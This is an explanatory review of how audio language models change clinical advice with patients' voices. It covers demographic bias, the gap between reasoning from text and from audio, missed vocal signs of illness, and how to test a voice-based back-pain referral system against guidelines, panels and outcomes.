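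The transcript results also suggest that something other than the voice changed the advice. Transcripts carry no voice cues, yet in five of the six models the surgery recommendation rate from transcripts fell outside the range between the text and audio rates. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery in 97.6% of cases from the original text and 14.8% from transcripts. About one word in 16 was wrong in the transcripts, and these small changes in wording seem to have been enough to reverse most of its recommendations.

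When answering directly from text, Gemini 2.0 Flash never recommended surgery, while Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended it for 166 of the same 170 patients. Because the models disagreed so widely, their text answers can't serve as a standard of good advice. The study is therefore much better at measuring whether advice changes with audio than whether the change harms patients. When the cases were spoken, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's rate of recommending surgery fell to 75.3%, which may well have been an improvement.

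Tam and Chen report accuracy for text but not for audio, so nobody can tell whether a shift between the two made the advice better or worse. Accuracy from text ranges from 55.5% to 76.2%, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 68.3% and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B at 63.9%. These scores must come from different runs than the direct answers in the table, because two models that disagree about nearly every patient can't both be right about two-thirds of the time on a yes-or-no question.

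Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended surgery for 47 patients from text and 54 from audio. These totals do not show how many patients received different advice. The number could be as low as seven, if the 54 include all of the 47, or as high as 101, if the two groups do not overlap. Determining the number requires the flip rate, the share of cases in which the recommendation changes. The researchers tested significance with Fisher's exact test, which also treats the text and audio results as if they came from different patients.

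GPT-4o-mini's overall rate from audio is 5.3%, but its rates for young, old, male and female voices are all between 2.6% and 3.9%. An overall rate can't fall outside the range of its subgroups, so the rates by age and sex must come from other recordings. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B have the same problem. Every direct-answer rate for audio matches a whole number of cases out of 170, which suggests that the headline comparison used one recording per case rather than a full set of voices.

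The paper's text reports that the models recognised age correctly 32.6% to 85.7% of the time, but its table gives 57.4% to 66.1%, apart from GPT-4o-mini at zero. The abstract says the study detected no effect of emotion, but the conclusion says emotion amplifies the bias. The rates for text with a speaker profile are identical to those for plain text in all 12 comparisons. This seems more likely to be a copying error than a real result, because models this easily swayed are unlikely to be unaffected by the profile every time.

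The main finding holds despite these problems, because a fall from 45 recommendations to 9 on the same 170 cases is far too large to be due to chance.

The age gaps are less secure because the older voices came from only six people. Synthesis also worked less well for the older voices. Whisper got 8.9% of their words wrong, compared with 6.1% for the young voices, and their clips were about eight seconds longer. The models may have responded to garbled words or to quirks of one or two speakers rather than to age. *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (2026) describes a statistical method that separates group effects from the effects of individual speakers and of what they say. The method removed many apparent biases that were really differences between speakers or sentences.

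The design in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) would separate the effect of the voice from that of the words more cleanly. The study tested voice agents on calls from 14 sectors, including healthcare. Each system acted once on the recording and once on the exact transcript. Mangla then subtracted the difference that a transcribe-then-reason system showed on the same calls, so recognition errors would not be mistaken for a response to the voice. Only 11 of 23 systems gained measurably more from hearing the call than the transcribing system did. For the other 12, the test found no sign that the sound of the call improved their decisions.

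### Voice traits outside medicine

Other experiments show that a speaker's traits can change a model's output. Holtermann and colleagues played 1,370 recordings of everyday speech to eight models. They paired each recording of a man with one of a woman of similar age and accent saying the same words. The models had to choose which of two terms described the speaker, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant". The odds that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a stereotypically male job were about 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's. When the model read the same words as text, with a typically male or female name attached, the ratio was about 1.3.

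The models that recognised gender most reliably were also the most biased, and those that barely recognised it showed almost no bias. If that pattern holds for medical advice, a model that recognises gender more reliably could treat patients less equally than the 2025 models did.

A speaker's accent can also change a model's answers. *VIBE* (2026) used real recordings to measure how far the mix of answers shifts with accent, and it included three of the MedVoiceBias models. DeSTA2.5 had the largest shift of any model tested, scoring 27.4 on one task where the two Qwen2.5-Omni models scored about 4. It also had the largest gap between men's and women's voices in the surgery test.

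*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the helpfulness of spoken advice across accents in three models. Answers to women with Eastern European accents scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two models produced nearly all the poor answers, while the third, the newer Qwen3-Omni, produced four of 879.

Some live voice products seem to judge a speaker's age mainly from the words. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four older-sounding synthetic voices read lines written for a young child, and asked each system how old the speaker was. OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 gave a child's age in all 40 attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gave an adult age in 19 of 40. A system that judges age from words would be unlikely to advise against surgery because a patient sounds old, but it might if the patient mentioned grandchildren.

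### Wording and patient details in text models

Language models without audio input also change their advice for non-clinical reasons. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), by Omar and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, is the largest test. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises its method and results. Omar's team gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions varying only the patient's social characteristics, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models more often directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. All nine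 models showed these patterns, which neither the clinical details nor guidelines justified.

The imaging result matters for back pain because a surgeon will usually want a scan before deciding. When patients talk, they also volunteer personal details, such as sleeping on a friend's sofa or being unable to take time off work, and an audio language model receives all of them.

A model's advice can change with the style of a case as well as the patient's identity. According to *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026), Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) found that typos, colourful language and cues to gender changed models' triage recommendations. Typos resemble a speech recogniser's mistakes, which may help to explain why the transcripts in MedVoiceBias affected the models so much. Clinicians may also be swayed by how a case reads, so a clinic would need to compare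 their treatment choices with the models'. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) includes both, for cases with altered gender, style or format.

Singh and colleagues tested how well language models handle medical cases told in a patient's words. They took 1,000 cases from US medical exam questions and had a language model retell each one in three ways: as a clinician would write it, as a patient preoccupied with money and work would tell it, and as a patient would tell it through family, tradition and bodily metaphor. An automated check confirmed that each retelling kept the original facts, and three doctors who read 300 of the retellings found no facts missing or altered. Twelve open models then answered the exam questions, with an average accuracy of 63.5% on the clinician's version, 54.6% on the money-and-work version and 53.1% on the family-and-tradition version. On average, the two patient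 versions led to 26% more wrong answers than the clinician's version.

In one case, a patient with a form of dementia says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Eight of 11 models chose the right disease when given the clinician's version, "no hallucinations", but eight chose Lewy body dementia, a disease known for visual hallucinations, when given the patient's words. They seem to have missed the denial and treated the symptom as present. The same mistake could happen with a patient who says "it's not like my foot's gone dead or anything".

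The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinician's, and the researchers generated them with a setting that allows more variation, so the style of speech may not explain the whole difference. But a gap of 6.8 points remained in 84 cases where the patient's version happened to include the entire original text.

Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed only 14% of the gap, and asking them to reason first did not significantly narrow it in any model. When the same model rewrote the account as a clinical summary and then answered from that summary, the gap halved and accuracy on the patients' versions rose by 3.9 points. However, the models sometimes invented plausible details when rewriting. Extracting the facts into a fixed form narrowed the gap just as much, but was 7.1 points less accurate than the written summary. For the back-pain system, this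 suggests that a short list of findings is better used as a check for the doctor than as the only input to the recommendation.

MedVoiceBias used synthetic voices to read out prepared descriptions, so it did not test real spoken accounts. Because these differ from typed cases in wording as well as sound, the change in advice could be larger than MedVoiceBias measured.

### Reasoning from speech and from text

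The models' recommendations could have shifted in every voice because they reason less well from audio, a weakness researchers have measured directly. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, one of the MedVoiceBias models, and found that its accuracy on spoken questions trailed its accuracy on the text versions by 3.1% on ordinary benchmarks and 19.7% on reasoning-heavy ones. *S³-Bench* (2026) compared speech models with the text models they are built on, using science questions. Nearly all did worse when the question was spoken, most by more than 5% and two by more than 10%.

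The gaps are much larger between fast voice products and the strongest text models. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, converted 2,931 questions from five text benchmarks into speech. The best text model averaged 54.0% and the best voice model 11.3%. On competition mathematics, GPT-5 scored 74.8% in text and OpenAI's GPT-realtime 6.1% in voice.

These were different models, though, and Lin and colleagues note that they can't isolate the effect of speech. GPT-4o, an older text model that also answers quickly, averaged only 16.5%. Most of the gap is therefore between a model that has time to reason and one that must reply at once. GPT-5 at its higher effort setting took about 36 seconds to begin answering, which is too slow for a conversation but would hardly matter for a referral decision in a clinic.

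Lin and colleagues also tested a system in which GPT-5 did the reasoning and a faster model did the talking. Accuracy in mathematics rose to 59.1%, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5 in text. On questions about long documents, it fell to 0.2%, compared with 80.8% for GPT-5 alone, because the talking model did not pass on exact wording. In a clinic, a similar loss might replace "six weeks" with a vague phrase such as "a while".

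Voice products have since adopted this division. GPT-Live-1, a voice model that OpenAI released in 2026, can delegate reasoning to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API*. *One model talks, another one thinks* reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 45.3% for OpenAI's previous voice mode. The text model works from what the voice model passes on, so it has the same bottleneck as a system that transcribes speech before reasoning about it.

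Voice models have also improved at multi-step tasks. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 customer-service-style tasks that required following rules and taking actions. GPT-5 completed 85% of them in text, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% in clean audio and 26% to 38% with noise and varied accents. On a newer version of the test, which is not directly comparable, Phonic 1.1 reached 82.8% and Gemini 4 Live 75.0%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. On a separate test of spoken reasoning questions, the best models now score above 99%, compared with 54.3% for GPT-4o's audio model. Scores that high leave almost no room for a gap between voice and text on those questions, but the test is now too easy to show whether one remains on harder problems.

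### Models of 2026

All six models in MedVoiceBias are out of date, and nobody has published a repeat of the surgery test on 2026 models. The closest study is *CliniCAST* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), which included Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio in a test of urgency ratings and found only weak effects of age and gender. Better reasoning should narrow the gap between text and audio, as it did for most of the older models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap widened when it reasoned first. Tam and Chen have published their dataset, so a developer could run the 170 cases through a current model and count how many recommendations change between text and audio.

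## Signs of illness in the voice that models miss

Advice should sometimes change when a patient speaks instead of typing, because the voice can carry signs of illness. "I've felt a bit run down this week" seems harmless when typed, but if a patient with back pain says it slowly, after a long pause, the cause could be a spinal infection that has spread to the blood, and the patient needs a hospital rather than a referral letter. An audio language model receives the slowness and the pause along with the words, but it may not use them.

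### How clinicians use the voice

Doctors treating an asthma attack notice whether the patient can finish a sentence in one breath. NHS Scotland's *management of acute asthma in adults in hospital* lists being unable to do so as a feature of acute severe asthma, along with a peak flow (the fastest the patient can breathe out) of 33–50% of their best, 25 or more breaths a minute, and a pulse of 110 or more. A nurse can notice the unfinished sentences over the phone. But NHS Scotland's companion page, *Recognition of acute asthma*, warns that none of the clinical signs is specific, alone or combined.

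Kim and colleagues took other cues from clinical references when they built CliniCAST, their test of urgency ratings. A stroke can slur speech and make its rhythm irregular. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can make patients drowsy or confused, so their replies come late and slowly. Before diagnosing a stroke, a clinician who hears slurring asks whether the patient normally talks like that, checks the face and arms, and arranges a scan.

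*Nurses’ experiences of text-based digital triage at primary healthcare centres in Sweden* cites earlier work by Eldh and colleagues, in which health workers felt that digital triage made them lose important information, such as the patient's voice.

### The same words with and without symptoms

Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 25 short patient statements for each of 12 conditions, including asthma, sepsis, stroke and Parkinson's disease. A speech synthesiser read every statement in eight voices, young and old, male and female, once plainly and once with instructions to wheeze, cough, slur or pause. This gave 2,400 pairs of clips with identical words. Fourteen models rated the clips on the Emergency Severity Index, a hospital triage scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

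The table gives results for eight of the models, in percent. The first three columns show how the symptom sounds changed the rating. The last column is from a separate test of reassuring words, which only five models could complete in the required format.

| Model | More urgent | Unchanged | Less urgent | Contradiction detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5 | 40.7 | 10.8 | 41.3 |
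| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.9 | 44.4 | 11.6 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.5 | 51.2 | 9.3 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.6 | 62.0 | 8.0 | – |
| Ultravox v0.5 | 28.2 | 42.5 | 28.8 | – |
| GPT-Audio | 22.6 | 67.7 | 9.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 16.5 | 73.4 | 10.1 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 1.0 | 98.1 | 0.8 | – |

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most responsive model, gave the same rating to two pairs in five. The "less urgent" column shows how much of the change in ratings is noise. Ultravox raised the urgency nearly as often as Gemini 3 Pro did, but it lowered the urgency just as often as it raised it, so its changes look random. That fits Billa's finding that Ultravox behaves almost exactly like a system that transcribes first. Qwen2-Audio usually changed the rating in the wrong direction, lowering the urgency in 34.5% of pairs and raising it in 8.7%.

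An unchanged rating isn't always a miss. Kim and colleagues removed the most revealing words from only eight of the 25 statements for each condition, so a model may have rated some of the others as urgent from the words alone. Hoarseness from laryngitis also doesn't usually call for faster treatment. The study did not set a correct rating for each clip, so it measures whether the sounds changed the ratings, not whether the triage was right.

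The stroke results are still worrying. Gemini 3 Pro gave both versions the same urgency rating in 96% of the stroke pairs, whereas the older Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the slurred version as more urgent in 54%. Across all 14 models, slurring raised the urgency rating in 18.7% of pairs and lowered it in 15.8%, even though the instructions listed slurring as a sign of the most urgent cases.

**Reassuring words.** Patients often play down their symptoms. To imitate this, Kim and colleagues made 1,056 clips in which the eight voices said 11 versions of "I'm fine" with the sounds of each condition. They asked the models whether the words and the sounds were consistent. The detection rate for the contradiction ranged from 22.5% for GPT-Audio-Mini to 74.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

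The five models together caught 97.7% of the contradictions with whooping cough and 91.4% of those with pneumonia, both of which cause loud coughs, but only 33.4% with stroke and 19.8% with sepsis. The instructions may have contributed to this gap, because they gave coughing, wheezing, laboured breathing, gasping and trouble speaking smoothly as examples of distress, but not slurring or drowsiness.

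Every clip in this test contained symptom sounds, so a model that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100%. The test had no clips of the same voices saying "I'm fine" normally, so nobody can tell how much of Gemini 3 Flash's score comes from detecting symptoms and how much from a habit of answering "inconsistent". Eighty-eight such clips, one for each sentence in each voice, would have measured the false alarms. The five models flagged only 15% of the clips with the slow speech of an underactive thyroid, so as a group they were not flagging clips indiscriminately, but one of them may have been.

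An experiment on pain shows how misleading a test without controls can be. Li, Dong and Vesal (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, asked models whether a speaker was in pain, using clips of people with and without it. Based on their figures, OpenAI's gpt-realtime answered "pain" for about 84% of the people in pain and 85% of those without it, so a test of only the first group would have made the model look accurate.

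Kim and colleagues tested the models on synthetic speech and used a single set of instructions for each test. When they tried two rewordings of the triage instructions with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 clips, the average rating fell from 2.90 to 2.72 and 2.60. The model's answers on whether a clip contained severe distress matched its answers under the original wording only 71.4% and 77.6% of the time, so some of the differences between models may depend on the wording.

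The symptoms were also synthetic. Two lung specialists reviewed the scripts, and reviewers checked 300 of the clips and found the sounds audible and plausible. But slurring and drowsiness lie outside a lung specialist's usual work, and a synthesiser can't fully reproduce how a real illness changes speech. *SpeechMedAssist* (2026), a paper on a speech model for medical consultations, partly avoids the problem by inserting recorded human coughs into dialogues that haven't yet mentioned a cough.

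### Text dominance

Kim and colleagues attribute the missed contradictions to text dominance, a tendency to rely on the words even when the sounds contradict them. A model that simply couldn't detect distress in a voice would be expected to guess, whereas a text-dominant model gives the answer the words suggest.

*DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on synthetic speech whose tone clashed with the meaning of the words, such as happy words in a sad voice. No model identified the emotion in the voice more than 14.6% of the time, though guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time. When a typed note also misdescribed the voice, the best score fell to 3.4%.

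Typed text can mislead a model about a speaker even when the spoken words fit the voice. Audio Flamingo 3 identified the speaker's age or sex correctly in 66.4% of clips when the spoken words suggested the wrong answer, but in only 8.2% when the spoken words fitted the voice and a typed sentence misdescribed the speaker. Clinics would routinely supply typed context, and if a referral letter reads "mild pain, coping well", the model may miss signs in the patient's voice that suggest otherwise. The doctor may not be able to detect the error from the model's confidence. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* cites a benchmark in which accuracy dropped sharply when text and audio conflicted, while confidence stayed high.

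*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on recordings whose accompanying text made a false claim about the speaker's emotion, sex or sincerity. On average, the models followed the text 78% of the time. The researchers then applied a probe, a small classifier trained to read one fact from a model's internal values, to Qwen2-Audio. The probe identified the speaker's sex perfectly from the values that reached the language model, yet the text influenced the answer about 18 times as much as the audio did.

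Stopping the middle layers from attending to the false claim in the text as the model wrote its answer reduced the share of answers that followed the claim from 100% to 38%. This worked when the model answered freely but not when it chose from a list of options, so a clinic that tests only with multiple-choice questions could reject a fix that works for free answers. The analysis covered only one older model, and larger models may combine text and sound differently.

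### Pain that the words don't mention

Li and colleagues ran the closest test to the back-pain case. They played 4,658 recordings of 51 volunteers to seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Omni. The volunteers held a hand in near-freezing water, or in warm water for comparison, while they read neutral sentences and then rated their pain aloud.

The models were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on pain clips and no-pain clips, so guessing earns 50%. All seven scored between 48.1% and 50.2% on the neutral sentences and between 89.1% and 99.7% on the spoken ratings. Giving them twenty labelled examples of the same speaker hardly helped.

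A simple classifier using 88 measurements of the sound, such as loudness and pitch, scored 65.7% at detecting pain in speakers who were not in its training data. A probe of the early layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 74.1%, but probes of deeper layers did worse. In this model, information about pain faded before it reached the answer, whereas Banerjee and colleagues found that information about the speaker's sex was fully preserved but not used. Developers would need to know which of these failures a model has, because telling it to pay more attention to the voice won't recover information that its encoder has discarded.

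Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the higher-pitched of two exaggerated clips every time and the louder one 96% of the time. But when it had to choose which of two clips from the same speaker was the painful one, it scored 52.4%, close to chance. It scored 82.2% when the prompt also included measurements of pitch, loudness and other values, and 89.4% with the measurements and no audio. The model could use these measurements to identify pain, but it could not reliably do so from the audio alone.

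This suggests having separate software measure the voice and give the measurements to the language model. It would need an earlier recording of the same patient, because the gains disappeared when the model had only one clip. A clinic could compare the back-pain patient's call today with last month's, but brief pain from cold water may sound quite different from eight months of back pain.

Two studies are more favourable about what models can hear. *CBT-Audio* (2026) tested ten open models on 1,802 patient utterances from 96 educational recordings of cognitive behavioural therapy, and found that audio could add to the transcript when models estimated distress. In *Hearing Health in Home Healthcare*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o's audio model describe patients' voices from 160 real home visits. GPT-4.1 produced illness scores from visit notes and vital signs, and patients who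 later needed hospital care scored higher on average. As the scores rose, the voice descriptions moved from "smooth" towards "breathy", "hoarse" and "monotone".

The trend across many patients doesn't show that the model could identify an individual sick patient, and the model may have used the words despite instructions to ignore them. It also declined to make clinical judgements from sound alone, but it would describe the sound. A description may be more useful to a clinic than a judgement, since the doctor can check something like "short of breath, pauses often" by listening.

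### Models trained on patients' voices

Specialised voice-analysis models learn to recognise one condition from recordings of people who have it. *Daily pain prediction using smartphone speech recordings of patients with spine disease* (Duey, Rana and colleagues, 2023) describes the most relevant one here. Sixty patients from a neurosurgery clinic recorded themselves at home and rated their pain. A simple classifier built on 384 observations separated high from low pain with 71% accuracy. It recognised 74% of the high-pain recordings and 67% of the low-pain ones, so it would miss about one painful day in four and raise a false alarm on one milder day in three. Each patient contributed about six observations, so this accuracy would carry over to new patients only if the researchers used each patient's recordings entirely for training or entirely for testing.

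*Detection of Chronic Musculoskeletal Pain Using Voice Characteristics* studied people aged 65 and over with chronic back or knee pain. For knee pain, its voice index had a sensitivity (the share of people with pain correctly identified) and a specificity (the share of people without pain correctly identified) above 80% on the training data and above 70% in cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training. To keep these differences from being mistaken for pain, the researchers excluded voice features that were linked to depression or dementia or that differed between men and women.

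Few such models leave the laboratory. *Clinical Decision Support Using Speech Signal Analysis*, a review of 72 studies of neurological disorders, found that only six (8%) went on to build applications. Software that diagnoses from sound is also legally a medical device. One measure that got further tracks how precisely people with ALS articulate. In *Operationalizing Clinical Speech Analytics*, patients regularly read ten sentences, held an "ah" and repeated "buttercup" into a phone or tablet. The US Food and Drug Administration gave the measure breakthrough status, which speeds up review but is not an authorisation. Everyone performs the same task, so the software can compare recordings directly, which is much easier than judging free conversation.

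A developer can also train a general audio model further. *MedSonor* (Yu, Chen and Wang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on real clinical sounds paired with spoken requests about them. On a test of such requests, the model's score rose from 0.33 to 0.79, against 0.56 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Without the paired examples, it reached only 0.60. The gain probably overstates the clinical benefit, because GPT-5.4 both wrote the training examples and graded the test. Six doctors who compared answers to 30 cases preferred MedSonor to six open models, though any two doctors agreed only about 60% of the time. On a benchmark of general medical questions, MedSonor scored 0.28, against 0.45 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

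### Stability and sensitivity

A clinic can require a system that hears patients to be both stable and sensitive. Stability means that a recommendation stays the same when only irrelevant voice cues, such as accent, change. Sensitivity means that the recommendation changes in the right direction when clinically relevant cues, such as breathlessness, change.

The flip rate measures stability. If the same statement in a different accent changes the recommendation more often than replaying the identical clip does, the accent has influenced the advice. To measure sensitivity, a clinic can use CliniCAST's pairs and subtract the wrong changes in recommendation from the right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 37.7 points on this measure, GPT-Audio 12.9 and Ultravox −0.6.

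Responding to signs of illness in the voice and staying stable across speakers are each easy to achieve alone. A system that reasons only from an accurate transcript is stable but can't respond to a gasp. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B did badly on both. It gave the same urgency rating to both items in 98.1% of CliniCAST's pairs, and in MedVoiceBias it recommended surgery 11.8 points less often for older voices. Kim and colleagues warn that making models more sensitive to sound could widen differences between groups, so developers need to repeat the stability tests after increasing a model's sensitivity.

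Someone also has to determine which cues are relevant to each decision. For the back-pain patient, a sharp breath on standing up can indicate how bad the pain is. A hoarse voice from a cold should not affect the decision. Slurred or drowsy speech is weak evidence of whether a spine surgeon could help, but it should stop the referral process and get the patient urgent attention.

### Age and frailty

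Age affects the risk of an operation mainly through frailty, a loss of physical reserve that makes it harder to recover from illness or surgery. People of the same age differ widely in how frail they are. A system that recommends against surgery because a patient sounds old would deny an operation to some fit 78-year-olds and miss the danger to some frail 60-year-olds.

CliniCAST found little effect of age. Symptom sounds raised the urgency in 23.1% of pairs with young voices and 23.3% with old ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the models' weak use of sound rather than demographic bias. Tam and Chen, by contrast, found significant age gaps in four of six models when the models answered directly.

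CliniCAST tested whether symptoms had the same effect in young and old voices. If a model rated every older speaker one level more urgent, the shift would appear in both clips of a pair and cancel out. MedVoiceBias could detect such a shift because it compared the recommendations themselves. The studies also covered different decisions, and a model is more likely to have learned that age counts against an operation than that it makes a cough less urgent. Part of the MedVoiceBias gap may also come from its older voices being synthesized less well.

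Models also seem to recognise a speaker's age and sex more easily than their emotions. In Xiong and colleagues' test, the gap was large for six of the seven models. A model could therefore miss a gasp but still be influenced by how old the patient sounds.

A system advising on surgery does not need to guess a patient's age from their voice. The clinic has the patient's date of birth, and the guess would often be wrong. In Tam and Chen's check of volunteers' recordings, 18% did not sound their stated age. A developer can give the system the age from the patient's records and test whether changing only the voice alters the advice, which it should not. The advice should change when the facts about frailty change, for example from "I walk to the shops every day" to "I need help getting out of a chair".

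A weak voice is ambiguous because ageing and illness both make speech quieter and breathier. The system could report the weak voice to the doctor and suggest measuring walking speed or grip strength, which are common checks for frailty.

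## Intended use and tests before patients are involved

Whether a weak voice should change the advice depends on who receives the advice and what they can do about it. Developers need to settle this in the statement of intended use before they test anything. *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), from the UK medicines and medical devices regulator (MHRA), divides the statement into four parts: what the software does, which patients it is for, who uses it, and in what environment. As a rule of thumb, a claim probably doesn't belong in the statement if the manufacturer can't run a trial to show that it is true.

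### An intended-use statement for the back-pain system

For the back-pain system, the statement might read:

The system helps general practitioners decide whether to refer a patient to a spine surgeon. It is for patients aged 18 to 80 who have had low back pain, with or without leg pain, for at least three months. Before the appointment, the patient answers questions aloud in English, using a tablet in a quiet room at the clinic. The system also receives the patient's date of birth and medicines from the clinic's records. It gives the doctor a list of the findings it relied on and one of four outputs: continue conservative care, refer to a spine surgeon, arrange same-day medical attention, or not enough information. The doctor checks the findings with the patient and makes the decision. The system does not choose an operation. It is not for patients who need an interpreter or who have a recent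 serious injury, cancer, a spinal infection, new bladder or bowel trouble, or worsening leg weakness.

Each clause requires a test.

| Clause | What the developer has to test |
|---|---|
| General practitioners | Whether GPs, rather than spine specialists, understand the output and notice wrong findings |
| Adults aged 18 to 80, pain for three months | Cases across the whole age range, plus patients whose pain began two weeks ago |
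| Spoken English | Recordings with the accents and speech impairments of the clinic's own patients |
| Tablet in a quiet room | Recordings from that tablet, including corridor noise and a talkative relative |
| Date of birth and medicines | Cases in which the record contradicts the patient |
| Four outputs | A separate error rate for each output |
| No choice of operation | Patients who ask which operation they need |
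| Exclusions | Patients with danger signs who use the system anyway |

If a manufacturer doesn't specify the patients, the MHRA assumes the widest possible group and expects evidence for all of it. Deleting "aged 18 to 80" would therefore mean testing teenagers and 95-year-olds too. In an invented example from the guidance, a company makes software to help general practitioners spot gall bladder cancer on ultrasound in adults aged 18 to 70, but its data come from one specialist centre, where expert radiographers used one type of scanner on mostly female patients. The company has to run a new study with general practitioners and narrow the age range, which delays authorisation by two years. A back-pain system tested only on fluent volunteers at a university hospital would have the same mismatch between claim and evidence.

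The exclusions are the hardest clause to apply. Doctors routinely look for excluded patients first. NICE's *Low back pain and sciatica in over 16s*, England's national guideline, tells them to rule out causes such as cancer, infection and injury. But in this clinic the patient talks to the system before seeing the doctor, so the system may receive the information that excludes the patient before the doctor does. The developer therefore has to show in testing that the system recognises excluded patients, such as people with new bladder trouble, and alerts someone at once.

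A general-purpose model will also answer questions that the statement doesn't cover. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that participants in the regulator's February 2026 workshop on language models in medicine thought disclaimers offered too little protection and wanted technical limits on what such software can do. A patient may well ask the tablet, "Do I need a fusion?" NICE's *Surveillance decision* restates its advice that doctors should not offer spinal fusion for low back pain outside a randomised trial. A reply recommending one would exceed the system's scope and contradict the guideline.

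### What counts as the right answer

Guidelines give the right answer for some cases. A patient who can't control their bladder needs same-day care, and one who has had two weeks of back pain and no other symptoms does not need a surgeon. Between these extremes, surgeons apply very different criteria. *Indications for surgery versus conservative treatment*, a systematic review of surgery for slipped discs, scored this variation from 0 (none) to 1 (maximum). Muscle weakness and failure of conservative treatment, two common reasons to operate, both scored 0.96. Testing a model against guidelines therefore can't show whether it is right in most of the cases where a doctor would want help.

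Past referral decisions are an easy substitute because every clinic has them on file, but a system that scores well against one region's decisions might only have learned that region's habits. *Practice variation in surgical treatment for lumbar degenerative disc disease* describes large differences in surgery rates between and within countries, which suggests that where patients live influences their treatment.

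A panel of specialists is the usual alternative. In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, Lenza, Buchbinder and colleagues (2017) followed patients in São Paulo whose surgeons had recommended a spine operation. A rehabilitation doctor and an orthopaedic surgeon each examined the patient without knowing the first surgeon's diagnosis or plan. If both favoured surgery or they couldn't agree, the case went to a board of nine senior spine surgeons. Of the 425 patients who completed the process, 143 (33.6%) still received a recommendation for surgery, including only 66 (15.5%) for the same operation. The reviewers recommended conservative care for 235 and concluded that 47 had no spinal condition.

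These figures overstate how often surgeons disagree about back-pain patients in general, because everyone in the study had already been told to have surgery, and a reviewer could only confirm the advice or change it. The study also can't show which opinion was right. But disagreement isn't limited to this hospital. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* (Ferreira, Zadro and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 studies and found that agreement on the need for surgery ranged from 0% to 83%, but rated the methods of 11 as poor.

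A developer could copy the São Paulo procedure but should keep each panellist's vote from before the discussion. If nine surgeons split six to three, only 67% of them agree with the majority, so a system can hardly be expected to agree with it more often. Disagreeing with a unanimous panel is a much more serious error than siding with three of nine. The panel should also judge each case twice, once from the recording alone and once with the examination and scans. If the surgeons change their minds after seeing the scan, the system could not have got the deciding information from the patient's account.

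The patient's later health is the most meaningful standard for judging the system's advice. Each patient's outcome is known for only one treatment, but random allocation makes it possible to compare groups instead. *Surgeon Recommendation and Outcomes of Decompression With vs Without Fusion* draws on a Norwegian trial in which surgeons stated which of two spine operations they preferred for each patient before the patient was randomly assigned to one. Of 222 patients, 116 received the preferred operation and 106 the other, so the researchers could check whether following the surgeon's preference led to better results. A developer could do the same with a trial of surgery against exercise, comparing patients whose allocated treatment matched the system's advice with the rest. The trial would need recordings, made at the start, of patients describing their pain. For the first rounds of testing,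 it is more practical to judge the advice against guidelines in clear cases and a panel's decisions in the others.

### Language models and a heart team

In a German study, *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues tested nine text models against the decisions of a hospital's heart team, a group of cardiologists, surgeons and other specialists. They gave the models the records of 80 patients with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the heart valve that leads to the body's main artery. In 2022 the team had chosen open surgery for 24 of these patients and, for the other 56, a new valve inserted through a catheter, a thin tube threaded through a blood vessel.

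A model that always answered "catheter" would agree with the team on 70% of patients. The researchers therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The model that always answers "catheter" has pₒ = pₑ = 0.7, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. The back-pain system needs the same correction, because if most patients in the test should continue conservative care, a system that never refers anyone will look accurate.

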